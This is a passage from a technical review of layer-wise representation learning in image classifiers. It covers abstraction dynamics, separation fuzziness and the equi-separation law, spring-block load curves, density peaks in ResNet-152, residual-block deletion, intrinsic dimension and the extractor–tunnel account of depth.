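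α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖).

If α is 1, shape has the same direction for both colours, and a linear probe trained only on red objects should also work on blue ones. As α falls, the probe makes more errors on blue objects.

They solved the training dynamics exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer, assuming symmetrical data and an output layer that is always at its optimum. Two kinds of variation matter. One separates cubes from spheres whatever their colour. The other is an interaction, which separates red cubes and blue spheres from red spheres and blue cubes. If ν is the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of the shape signal, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). Each kind grows at a rate proportional to its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets. At the end of training,

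α_final = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)),

where ν_x and ν_y are the ratios for the inputs and targets. With ν_x = 0.45 and ν_y = 0.14, for instance, the inputs have an abstraction of 0.38, the targets 0.75 and the trained hidden layer 0.60.

If the shape signal is stronger overall, the network learns this simpler part first and the interaction catches up later, so abstraction rises above its final value and then declines. With smaller initial weights, abstraction gets closer to 1 and stays there longer, so the stages should separate more cleanly. Adding layers brings the last hidden layer closer to the targets, so with eight hidden layers, abstraction in the same example ends at 0.72.

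Yang, Saxe and Latham checked these predictions in small ResNets with 32 channels per layer. The computer-generated images showed red and blue cubes and spheres, with varying backgrounds, sizes and orientations. For each setting, the researchers trained networks from 20 random seeds for 50 epochs.

| Sweep | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weight variance scale, two residual blocks | 0.03, 0.3, 3 and 30 | Larger initial weights lowered the maximum abstraction in the last layer |
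| Depth, variance scale fixed at 0.1 | 2, 4, 6 and 8 residual blocks | Deeper networks ended with higher abstraction in the last layer |

In the eight-block networks, abstraction also rose from layer to layer. The theory thus correctly predicts the direction of the effects in real convolutional networks, though the task had two clean binary concepts and targets that the researchers designed. The theory for linear networks also predicts perfect abstraction whenever the targets contain no interaction, but in ReLU networks a strong enough interaction in the inputs can prevent it.

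### Robustness that appears early and fades

Later training can also make the early layers less robust to image corruption. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares the representations of clean images with those of the same images corrupted by, for example, noise or blur. In the first layers of a ResNet-18, the CKA similarity between the two peaked early in training and then declined, more steeply for severe corruption. In deeper stages, it fluctuated without a clear trend. In the early layers, the estimated information shared by the two representations also fell.

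High CKA at the start is weak evidence on its own, since a barely trained layer might respond similarly to both versions because it doesn't yet pick out fine detail. A better test is whether preserving the early weights improves accuracy. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and tested it on corrupted images. Standard training gave 39.2% accuracy. Freezing the shallow layers early in training gave 42.5%. Resetting them partway through to an earlier checkpoint, then training them at a much lower learning rate, gave 43.1%.

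In a MobileNetV2 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, both methods lowered the error on corrupted images but slightly reduced accuracy on clean ones, from 84.6% to 84.2%. The benefit there was therefore specific to corruption, unlike the general improvement in accuracy that Raghu and colleagues found freezing layers can bring. The result also means that shallow layers can settle early, as measured by similarity scores, and still change later in ways that affect what the network can do.

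### Does "simple first" hold for natural images?

The studies agree on an order partly because they define "simple" differently. Nakkiran and colleagues call a function simple if a shallow model can compute it, though they acknowledge that the right measure is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the initial weights. Refinetti and colleagues define simplicity by the statistics of the inputs. The two definitions can give different results for the same model. The single neuron in Refinetti and colleagues' derivation uses increasingly complex statistics as it trains, but its decision boundary stays straight, so its function never becomes more complex.

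Calling a property simple because networks learn it early also risks circularity. Hermann and Lampinen's measure avoids this because they can probe an untrained network. However, the resulting ranking is specific to their images. Shape ranked above texture in those images, whereas earlier work they cite found that standard ImageNet networks classify more by texture than by shape.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) offers a formal alternative called leap complexity, which is roughly the largest number of new input variables that a network must combine at once to make further progress. A function of many variables can be easy to learn if the network can build it up one variable at a time. The proofs cover two-layer fully connected networks with random inputs, which are very unlike photographs.

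For natural images, the best evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where networks use averages and pairwise correlations between pixels before finer structure. These statistics include broad cues such as the blue backgrounds that birds and ships share. Refinetti and colleagues did not test ImageNet because they would have needed a generative model for each of its 1,000 classes. Learning pixel statistics in a particular order also does not imply learning human concepts in a particular order. A network as a whole can move from coarse to fine statistics while its deepest channels go straight to detecting objects, as those channels did in the scene classifier that Bau and colleagues analyzed.

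## How do the classes separate across layers?

He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how tightly each class clusters around its own mean, which a linear probe doesn't show because it only tests whether straight boundaries can separate the classes. They found that in many trained networks, every layer tightens the clusters by about the same factor. This pattern is clearest in fully connected networks and looser in convolutional ones. In a deep ResNet, a different measure suggests that classes form separate clusters abruptly, in the last few layers.

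### Separation fuzziness

He and Su's measure compares the spread of images around their class mean with the spread of the class means. Let x_ki be the activations for image i of class k, x̄_k the mean of the n_k images in that class, and x̄ the mean of all n images. The two kinds of spread are

SSb = (1/n) Σ_k n_k (x̄_k − x̄)(x̄_k − x̄)ᵀ (between classes),

SSw = (1/n) Σ_k Σ_i (x_ki − x̄_k)(x_ki − x̄_k)ᵀ (within classes).

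The separation fuzziness is

D = Tr(SSw SSb⁺),

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. SSb usually has no ordinary inverse, because the means of K classes differ along at most K − 1 directions. SSb⁺, the Moore–Penrose inverse, inverts it along those directions only. D therefore takes each principal direction of variation among the class means, divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance, and adds up the results. Lower values mean better separated classes.

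Suppose two classes of equal size have means four units apart. Each mean is two units from the overall mean, so the between-class variance is 4. If each class has a variance of 1 along the line joining the means, D is 1/4. If the means are two units apart and the classes have the same variance as before, D is 1. Spread at right angles to that line does not affect D.

### A constant factor per layer

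He and Su trained fully connected networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers on 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, which they shrank to 10×10 pixels. If D_0 is the fuzziness of the raw pixels and D_l the fuzziness after l layers, then on the training images

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0,

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1. They call this the law of equi-separation. It implies that log D falls in a straight line from layer to layer. They tried three optimisation methods at each depth, and in all nine networks the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.

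In one of the 20-layer networks, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the fuzziness that remained. The number of layers needed to halve D is

ln 2 / ln(1/0.818) = 0.693 / 0.201 = 3.45.

After 19 layers, just before the final classifier, 0.818¹⁹ or about 2% of the original fuzziness was left.

These fits partly reflect selection. For each network, He and Su tried five or seven learning rates and kept the one that gave the best fit to the law. The law was also unclear without batch normalisation. The correlations therefore show how regular the separation can be under suitable settings, but they don't establish what is typical.

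More layers don't always separate the classes better, because each layer in a deeper network can reduce D by a smaller fraction (ρ closer to 1). The 20-layer networks ended with a higher D than the 8-layer ones. The depth with the lowest final D was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. An 8-layer network with only 20 units per layer separated the classes poorly, but He and Su suggest that extra units improve separation little once the layers are wide enough.

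He and Su also argue that equal steps make a network more robust. Suppose two layers together reduce D to a quarter of its initial value, and a disturbance to the weights raises each layer's ratio by 0.01. If each layer halves D, the disturbed network reduces it to 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.260 of its initial value. If one layer makes the whole reduction and the other leaves D unchanged, the figure is 0.26 × 1.01 = 0.263. Equal ratios always minimise the damage when the disturbance changes every ratio by the same amount, though He and Su consider such a disturbance unlikely in practice.

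The evidence linking the law to accuracy is thin. It comes from comparing a normally trained 20-layer network with one whose first ten layers were trained before its last ten. Both fitted all 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The normal network followed the law more closely and classified 23.85% of test images correctly, against 19.67% for the other. Both scores are low, and training in two steps could have reduced accuracy for reasons unrelated to the law.

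### From lower layers to upper layers

The law appears only during training. In a network with random weights, D can rise from layer to layer. Early in training, the lower layers reduce D faster than the upper ones, which catch up later. In a 20-layer network trained for 600 epochs, the straight line became visible at about epoch 100 and then grew steeper and clearer.

In an 8-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, He and Su tracked the ratio D_{l+1}/D_l for each layer and found that it settled earlier in the lower layers. This order agrees with the bottom-up convergence that similarity scores show. The ratio compares a layer's output with its own input, so it comes closer to isolating that layer's contribution than a similarity curve does.

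### Neural collapse

If training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly, its last hidden layer often approaches a simple arrangement, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020 and called neural collapse. The activations of each class converge towards their mean. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre and from each other, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. The cosine of the angle between any two of K class means, measured from the centre, is −1/(K − 1). For ten classes that is −0.11, an angle of about 96°. The final classifier's weights line up with the means, so the network in effect chooses the class with the nearest mean.

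Complete collapse would make both SSw and D zero. In the 20-layer network, D at the last hidden layer kept changing until after epoch 400, long after the straight line had appeared. He and Su conclude that the law emerges before neural collapse. But D can level off without reaching zero, so a plateau alone doesn't prove that the classes have collapsed.

Where the law holds, collapse can't be confined to the last layer. For D after 19 layers to fall from 2% of its original value to 0.2%, with each layer still shrinking D by the same factor ρ, ρ would have to drop from 0.818 to about 0.72. D after ten layers would then fall from 13% to 4%. He and Su saw ρ decrease during training. They name 2022 experiments by Ben-Shaul and Dekel, which tracked neural collapse in interior layers, as perhaps the closest earlier work. The law is compatible with dividing a network into an "extractor" that makes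 the classes linearly separable and a "tunnel" that mostly compresses the result, because classes can keep tightening after they become separable.

### The law in convolutional networks

He and Su tested several convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with less regular results.

| Network | Does D fall by a constant factor? |
|---|---|
| AlexNet and VGG-13, with 5×5 filters and extra input channels | Approximately, at each layer |
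| VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19 without that tuning | Loosely |
| VGG-11 without pooling and with equal width throughout | Only at some widths: 64 channels on Fashion-MNIST, 16 on CIFAR-10 |
| Small ResNets with 8 channels | At each block, but not at each layer |
| ResNet-18 | Less clearly than in shallower ResNets |
| DenseNet-161 | At each block |

According to He and Su, the law holds in convolutional networks only when depth, filter size, pooling and image size are delicately balanced. They suggest that a different measure might suit these networks better. One likely problem is that D treats each position in a feature map as a separate unit. If a cat moves a few pixels to the left, the same features appear in different units, and D counts the shift as spread within the class. The results for ResNets probably improve when D is measured across whole blocks because a layer inside a block computes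 only part of what the block adds to its input.

### Why the law often fails

Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2025), in *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, note that just as many networks break the law as follow it. They use a simpler measure,

S_l = log( Tr(SSw) / Tr(SSb) ),

which counts spread in every direction. They call the plot of S_l against l the load curve. The drop at each layer, d_l = S_{l−1} − S_l, is that layer's share of the work. A straight load curve means equal shares. A concave curve falls slowly at first and steeply later, so the deep layers do most of the separating. In a convex curve the shallow layers do most of it.

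Shi and colleagues trained eight-layer fully connected networks on 2,560 MNIST images, varying the networks' nonlinearity and the amount of noise in training. To control nonlinearity, they replaced the ReLU with max(αx, x), which is linear when α = 1 and a ReLU when α = 0. To add noise, they corrupted the labels and pixels, raised the learning rate, used smaller minibatches or applied more dropout, which switches off random units during training. Strong nonlinearity with little noise gave concave curves, and weak nonlinearity with a lot of noise gave convex ones. Networks between these extremes had nearly straight curves and the highest test accuracy.

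They explain this by analogy with a chain of blocks joined by springs. One end is fixed, and the training loss pulls on the other. The stretch of each spring represents d_l. The idea came from a folding ruler. When they pulled it slowly by one end, the outer segments opened and the inner ones stuck, but when they shook it while pulling, all the segments opened evenly.

If x_l = d_1 + … + d_l is the position of block l, its equation of motion is

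ẍ_l = k(x_{l+1} − 2x_l + x_{l−1}) − γẋ_l + f_l + εξ_l.

The left side is the block's acceleration, taking its mass as 1. The first term on the right equals k(d_{l+1} − d_l), where k is the stiffness of the springs, and is the difference between the pulls of the two neighbouring springs. The second term damps the motion. The third, f_l, is friction, which represents the effect of nonlinearity on the gradients. The last is a random force of strength ε, which represents noise in training.

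Friction can differ by direction. It resists movement towards the pulling end with strength μ→ and movement away from it with strength μ←. With no noise, and a strong enough pull to move every block, the chain comes to rest when

d_{l+1} − d_l = μ→ / k.

Each spring therefore stretches more than the one before it, which gives a concave load curve. Strong noise shakes the blocks in both directions, so both kinds of friction matter, and the difference becomes approximately

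d_{l+1} − d_l ≈ (μ→ − μ←) / (2k).

The table applies these formulas to a chain of seven blocks and eight springs with a total stretch of 1.

| Noise | μ→/k | μ←/k | First spring | Last spring | Load curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Straight |
| None | 0.02 | Any | 0.055 | 0.195 | Concave |
| Strong | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.125 | 0.125 | Straight |
| Strong | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.195 | 0.055 | Convex |

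The model reproduces the full range of load curves only if μ← is larger than μ→. Shi and colleagues argue that this fits real networks because noise accumulates as activations pass through the layers, so the deepest layers have the noisiest gradients.

On this account, the law holds only when noise offsets nonlinearity, which ordinary training does not guarantee. This would explain why He and Su had to search for suitable learning rates. Shi and colleagues also cite proofs of the law for linear networks with particular data and initial weights, but adding noise made the load curve convex even in a linear network.

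Shi and colleagues tested the theory on a convolutional network with six layers of 16 channels, trained on MNIST. After about 4,000 epochs the load curve was concave. They then introduced 5% dropout and resumed training, which straightened the curve and improved test accuracy. Raising dropout to 30% after 8,000 epochs made the curve convex and reduced accuracy. The theory had predicted the direction of these changes. This is better evidence for it than the resemblance between the curves, because Shi and colleagues chose the friction and noise values to make the curves similar.

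The test network was unusual, though, because Shi and colleagues enlarged its maps again after each pooling step to keep all layers the same size. Their theory assumes that the inner layers are alike, and they say that networks with varied layers will need refined measures and new mechanical models. There were exceptions even in fully connected networks. With larger training sets, some load curves were wavy. On CIFAR-10, when the learning rate was the source of noise, the most accurate networks had slightly concave curves. In a 20-layer network trained on MNIST, separation stalled or got worse between layers 14 and 18, which a chain with equal springs wouldn't predict.

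### Clusters that appear late in ResNet-152

Doimo looked for clusters without using class labels. For each of 90,000 ImageNet images from 300 classes, the thesis estimates how densely other images surround it in a layer of a trained ResNet-152:

density = k / (N V),

where N is the number of images and V is the volume of the smallest ball that contains the image's k nearest neighbours. An image that lies in a denser region than all its neighbours marks a peak. Two peaks count as separate only if the density between them dips by more than sampling error could explain. The labels come in afterwards, to show which images each peak contains.

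| Layer | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | Two, roughly light images and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 | Two, mostly animals and mostly objects |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of all images |
| 145 and 148 | Many smaller peaks, for single classes or groups such as birds or ships |
| 152 | About one per class |

The network first discards a grouping by brightness, then roughly separates animals from objects, and finally divides these groups into classes. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, reached only 0.22 for animals against objects. For the 300 classes, the index stayed near zero until layer 142 and then rose to 0.55. The final peaks still reflect the coarser groups. When Doimo joined the peaks with the shallowest dips between them, the animal classes formed a tree much like a biological taxonomy, with mammals on one branch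 and similar dog breeds side by side.

The late change also appears in each image's 30 nearest neighbours. Through the middle of the network, about 95% of them stayed the same from one recorded layer to the next, but only 55% did at layer 142. Part of this drop may come from the architecture. Layer 142 ends the third of the network's four stages, and neighbours also changed noticeably at other stage boundaries, where the feature maps shrink.

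Density peaks can appear abruptly even while D falls steadily. In the earlier example with two classes, suppose each class follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The combined density has a single peak until the means are more than two units apart, which is when D drops below 1. A layer that reduces D from 1.20 to 0.98, a factor of 0.818, therefore raises the number of peaks from one to two, even if every other layer shrinks D by the same factor. Linear probes, which can separate classes without a dip in density between them, improved almost steadily on the same ResNet-152. Neither He and Su nor Doimo measured both D and density peaks in one network, so it is unknown how much of the jump this threshold explains.

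The choice of measure also affects comparisons with the output layer. In the ResNet-152, linear CKA with the output rose steadily from the early layers. With a Gaussian kernel, CKA rose more sharply as Doimo narrowed the kernel to focus on closer neighbours. The layer where neighbours began to share a class depended on the dataset. It was about layer 34 on CIFAR-10 and layer 142 on ImageNet. VGG-19 also formed its ImageNet class peaks near the output, but most of AlexNet's peaks still mixed several classes at the end. A vision transformer formed its peaks more gradually, starting in the middle of the network.

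### Sudden and gradual change during training

Doimo also followed the ResNet-152's output layer through 90 epochs of training. The network first learned to separate animals from objects at this layer. After one epoch, about 90% of an image's nearest neighbours were on the same side of that division as the image. Agreement on the 300 classes grew mostly in the first 13 epochs. The density peaks, which seem to form suddenly across layers, developed gradually during training, and their match with the classes improved at a roughly constant rate until the end.

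*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) reports sudden reorganisations during training. Jithendrakumar fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNets for 50 epochs and, every five epochs, measured class separability, the share of the total spread that lies between classes. A "phase transition" was any change of more than 5% of the starting value in at least one of four monitored blocks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 averaged 0.7 transitions, ResNet-50 7.7 and ResNet-101 8.7.

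Each run was measured only about ten times, and the two deeper networks had a transition at nearly every measurement. A steady drift of just over 1% per epoch would produce the same count, so these transitions are weak evidence of sudden change. Runs with more transitions had lower test accuracy, with correlations of −0.84 on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 on CIFAR-100, but most of this relationship reflects differences between the three architectures. When Jithendrakumar controlled for architecture without assuming a linear effect of depth, neither correlation remained statistically significant.

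Separation can also reverse during training. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalization*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer fully connected network to tell odd from even digits in 8,192 MNIST images. They scaled every image's hidden activations to the same length, then tracked the radius of each class and the distance between the class centres. For the first 12 to 15 epochs, the classes shrank and moved apart. The classes then slowly expanded and moved back towards each other, though not as far as their starting positions, while the training error kept falling.

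About 800 images that the network still misclassified at the turning point caused the expansion. Ciceri and colleagues call these images stragglers. The network could fit them only by reducing the separation it had achieved for the other images. Training without the stragglers eliminated the expansion, but training without the same number of random images did not. About 85% of the stragglers were the same in runs with different initial weights, compared with 9% for random sets of that size. Removing the stragglers also raised the test error much more than removing random images did.

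This reversal is slow, and it may not occur in deep convolutional networks. Ciceri and colleagues studied only the first hidden layer of fully connected networks and saw different patterns closer to the output. They caution against expecting such clear results in modern convolutional networks.

A sudden rise in accuracy doesn't have to come from a sudden change in the hidden layers. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to succeed on test data only much later. They split the network into an encoder φ, which produces the last hidden representation, and a readout W, the final linear layer:

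f(x) = Wφ(x).

Chou and colleagues measured the encoder's progress by projecting the representation onto random subspaces and finding the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes were still linearly separable at least half the time. A lower number means the classes are easier to separate. In fully connected networks and transformers trained on arithmetic and logic tasks, this number was already falling before test accuracy rose sharply. Roughly 20–80% of the total decrease on training data, and 5–50% on test data, came before that point. Meanwhile, the readout's updates favoured the training examples. They conclude that the representation improves slowly throughout, which is evidence against the view that grokking begins with lazy training, in which hidden representations barely change, and then switches abruptly to feature learning.

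They also re-examined a reported case of grokking on MNIST images. The representation got worse before test accuracy rose, and both effects disappeared with ordinary initial weights and the full training set. Their main experiments did not use convolutional networks, but Fröhlich and colleagues used probes and found a similar gap between representation and readout early in the ordinary training of a ResNet-50.

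## What do additional layers contribute?

The usual account of depth is that each layer combines the features below it into more complex ones, so extra layers let a network recognise more. A rival account is that a network finishes building its features at an intermediate layer, and the layers above mostly refine and compress them. The rival account fits networks trained on small images of a few classes fairly well, but networks trained on larger and more varied images tend to use more of their layers to build features.

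### Deleting residual blocks

A direct way to test whether a trained network needs a layer is to remove it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie did this without retraining in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). A residual block computes y = F(x) + x, so deleting F passes the block's input unchanged to the next block. In a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network with 54 blocks, deleting a single block had no noticeable effect, except that deleting one that shrinks the feature maps raised the error modestly. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no shortcuts, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance.

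Veit and colleagues explain the difference by expanding the formula. Two blocks in a row compute

y = x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x)),

so the signal can pass through both functions, either one or neither. That makes four paths, and n blocks make 2ⁿ. Deleting a block removes half of the paths through a ResNet, but it breaks the only path through a VGG network.

Deleting more blocks raised the ResNet's error gradually at first, from about 6% for the full network to about 20% with ten blocks missing, but the error rose steeply by the time 20 were gone. Swapping blocks also raised the error gradually, even though it put some late blocks before early ones. In a strict hierarchy, where each block needs the features that the previous one built, a swap should do much more harm.

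Short paths also supply most of the gradient during training, because the gradient shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passes through. Almost all of it came from paths 5 to 17 blocks long, which are only 0.45% of all paths. When Veit and colleagues trained only 23 randomly chosen blocks of a network per minibatch, which produces paths of about that length, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training.

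These tests show that a ResNet doesn't depend heavily on any one block, though many small contributions from the blocks could still add up. We learn little from deleting a layer in a VGG network, because the next layer then receives input unlike any it was trained on. Accuracy would collapse even if the deleted layer only compressed its input.

Training a shallower network from scratch avoids this problem. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) used blocks that each add up several functions computed in parallel. With ten functions per block, a 14-layer network had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.37% and 6.61% for two versions of the 110-layer ResNet with the same 1.7 million parameters. An 8-layer network of that size had a higher error of 7.37%. On this dataset, then, a network can replace most of its depth with width and lose little accuracy.

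### Easy images settle early

Additional layers may matter for some images and not others. Baldock and colleagues measured this with their nearest-neighbour probes, placed at points from the input to the softmax output. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which the probe and all later probes match the network's final answer. If the final answer is "dog" and the probes after layers 1 to 6 predict cat, dog, cat, dog, dog and dog, the prediction depth is 4.

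In ResNet-18, the average prediction depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, followed by SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This order matches the datasets' apparent difficulty. Within a dataset, networks were more likely to correctly classify images with a low prediction depth, and networks trained from different seeds agreed on these images more often. Networks also tended to learn them earlier in training.

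The late layers do some memorisation. Baldock and colleagues trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 after randomising 40% of the labels. Probes at the early layers tended to assign a mislabelled training image to its true class, while probes at later layers assigned it the false label the network had learned.

Late layers can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18's final predictions were right 25% of the time, while a probe at layer 4 was right 98% of the time. These images were extreme cases, in which the network settled on an answer late when the image was new to it but early when the image was in its training set. The probe's advantage is therefore weak evidence about other images. Baldock and colleagues explicitly don't claim that settling on an answer earlier (a lower prediction depth) is enough for good accuracy, and they would expect a network with frozen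 later layers to generalise poorly.

### Intrinsic dimension

If late layers compress a representation, the representation should take fewer numbers to describe. The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them without much loss. A curled-up sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it occupies three-dimensional space.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it from the distances between each image and its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. In a high-dimensional space a point has many neighbours at nearly the same distance, so r₂ is only slightly larger than r₁. If the density of points is roughly constant over such short distances, the maximum-likelihood estimate for N images is

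d = N / Σᵢ ln(r₂ᵢ / r₁ᵢ).

An average logarithm of 0.05, which means that the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first, gives d = 20.

"Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks" (Ansuini et al., 2019) estimates the intrinsic dimension of hidden-layer representations, roughly the number of variables needed to describe them, in 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the intrinsic dimension for images of a single class rose to between 100 and 120 at around 20–40% of the network's depth, then fell. At the last hidden layer, the intrinsic dimension for images from all classes ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet, and networks with lower values had lower test error (a correlation of 0.94). The intrinsic dimension stayed flat across the layers of an untrained VGG-16, and it remained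 high at the last hidden layer of networks trained on shuffled labels.

Principal component analysis gave much larger numbers than the intrinsic dimension estimates. In VGG-16's last hidden layer, about 200 components were needed to explain 90% of the variance, while the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 18. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the images' representations lie on a curved surface.

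*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proved that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and batch normalisation can each stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. A function with this limit can bend a sheet or flatten it into a line, but it can't turn the sheet into a solid block. Since the estimates do rise, they can't be tracking the true dimension, even with a constant bias. Their rise and fall therefore doesn't show that early layers expand the representation and late ones compress it.

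Schulte and Rügamer found that the estimates instead rise and fall with the entropy of the variance. This entropy is high when the variance is spread evenly over many principal components and low when a few dominate. On this reading, late layers still compress the representation, in the sense of concentrating its variance. This explanation may be incomplete, because Ansuini and colleagues' count of principal components followed a similar pattern in trained and untrained networks, while their estimate of intrinsic dimension did not.

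### The extractor and the tunnel

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) gave the most precise version of the second account of depth. They proposed that a sufficiently large network splits into an extractor, whose layers make the classes linearly separable, and a tunnel, whose layers compress the resulting representations and add little accuracy. They set the start of the tunnel at the first layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy, and also tried a threshold of 98%.

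| Network | Training set | Layer that reaches 95% | Layer that reaches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

CINIC-10 combines CIFAR-10's images with shrunken ImageNet photographs from the same ten classes. By either threshold, more than half of VGG-19's layers are in the tunnel. In ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold by three percentage points moves the start of the tunnel nine layers deeper, so the boundary is much less distinct.

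Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression by numerical rank, the number of a representation's principal components whose variance is more than a thousandth of the largest. In VGG-19, the rank fell across the tunnel layers to about ten, the number of CIFAR-10 classes. It stayed higher in ResNet-34 and spiked at layer 29, where the second-to-last stage ends. Because the threshold depends on the largest variance, the rank can fall when that variance grows, even if the others are unchanged.

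### How accuracy can level off while separation improves

VGG-19's classes kept separating inside the tunnel, with less spread within each class and more distance between class centres, even though probe accuracy had almost stopped rising. Both can happen because accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary an image falls on.

Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves with the same variance, and D is their separation fuzziness, the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance. The best straight boundary then has an accuracy of

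Φ(1/√D),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Now suppose that D starts at 1 and every layer multiplies it by 0.818, as in He and Su's fully connected network.

| After layer | D | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 84.1% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 95.1% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 99.7% |
| 15 | 0.05 | >99.9% |
| 19 | 0.02 | >99.9% |

By the 95% criterion, this imaginary network has a 5-layer extractor and a 14-layer tunnel, yet all 19 layers do the same thing. A plateau in probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has two kinds of layer. Better evidence is that measurements of the weights and of accuracy on new tasks also change at about the same depth.

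### How the tunnel forms during training

The numerical rank of VGG-19's deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, about a fifth of an epoch. It stayed low until the end of training, while the rank of the early layers tended to rise. Low rank alone doesn't mean that a layer has learned to separate the classes, because it appears long before the network is accurate.

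Masarczyk and colleagues also compared weights at checkpoints ten epochs apart and found that the tunnel's weights changed much less than the extractor's. The boundary was visible early in training and hardly moved afterwards. But the small changes in the tunnel mattered, because resetting its layers to their initial weights significantly worsened the network's performance. Zhang and colleagues found that upper VGG layers tolerate resetting, but they reset one layer at a time, so the two results are compatible.

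The extra layers seem unnecessary if the network is trained without them from the start. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG networks with fewer convolutional layers on two five-class tasks taken from CIFAR-10. Accuracy was similar to VGG-19's unless the network was shorter than VGG-19's extractor. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) applies this by tracking how far the classes have collapsed at each layer during training, locating the end of the extractor, and simplifying the network accordingly. The smaller image classifiers performed about as well as the originals.

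### Depth, width and number of classes

In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, the tunnel started at the fourth layer regardless of depth, so extra layers only lengthened the tunnel. VGG-16 and VGG-19 also had extractors of equal length. But in the ResNets, the extractor was longer in the deeper network, ending at layer 13 in ResNet-18 and layer 20 in ResNet-34.

Width had a smaller effect. The table gives the layer at which each network reached the 95% threshold on CIFAR-10.

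| Network | Quarter width | Normal width | Double width |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 24 | 20 | 24 |

Masarczyk and colleagues conclude that wider networks have longer tunnels. The table supports this only for the increase from quarter to normal width. Doubling the normal width left the tunnel the same length in three networks and shortened it in the fourth.

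Training on more classes generally lengthened the extractor. ResNet-34's extractor had 9 layers when the network was trained on three or five CINIC-10 classes and 17 when it was trained on all ten. The number of images seemed to matter less, because VGG-19's tunnel began at the same layer on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger CINIC-10.

### What compression costs on new data

A network trained to tell cats from trucks does not need to preserve the differences between breeds of cat. If its late layers remove those differences, a probe for breed should work better on an earlier layer.

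Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 and fitting probes for ten CIFAR-100 classes. Probe accuracy on these out-of-distribution (OOD) classes usually peaked just before the tunnel, then declined along with the numerical rank. In VGG-19, the decline started at about the seventh layer for every new dataset they tried. The decline was mildest for STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Removing ResNet-34's shortcuts made the decline steeper.

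Earlier layers can also help when the classes stay the same and only the images change. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained probes on images from the changed distribution and compared the last hidden layer with the best earlier one. In ResNets, the earlier layer was 16.8 percentage points more accurate on digits whose colours had become misleading, and 6.3 and 1.6 points more accurate on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The gains in vision transformers were at most 1.3 points. But *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds a related trend in pretrained transformers, where the best layer to probe moves earlier as the new data become less like the training data.

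### When the tunnel shrinks or disappears

The 2023 experiments used only 32×32 images. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (Harun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested how far the results extend, using 64 networks and 8,604 linear probes. Most of the networks were trained on 100 ImageNet classes, at resolutions from 32×32 to 224×224, and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The architectures included VGG networks, ResNets and vision transformers.

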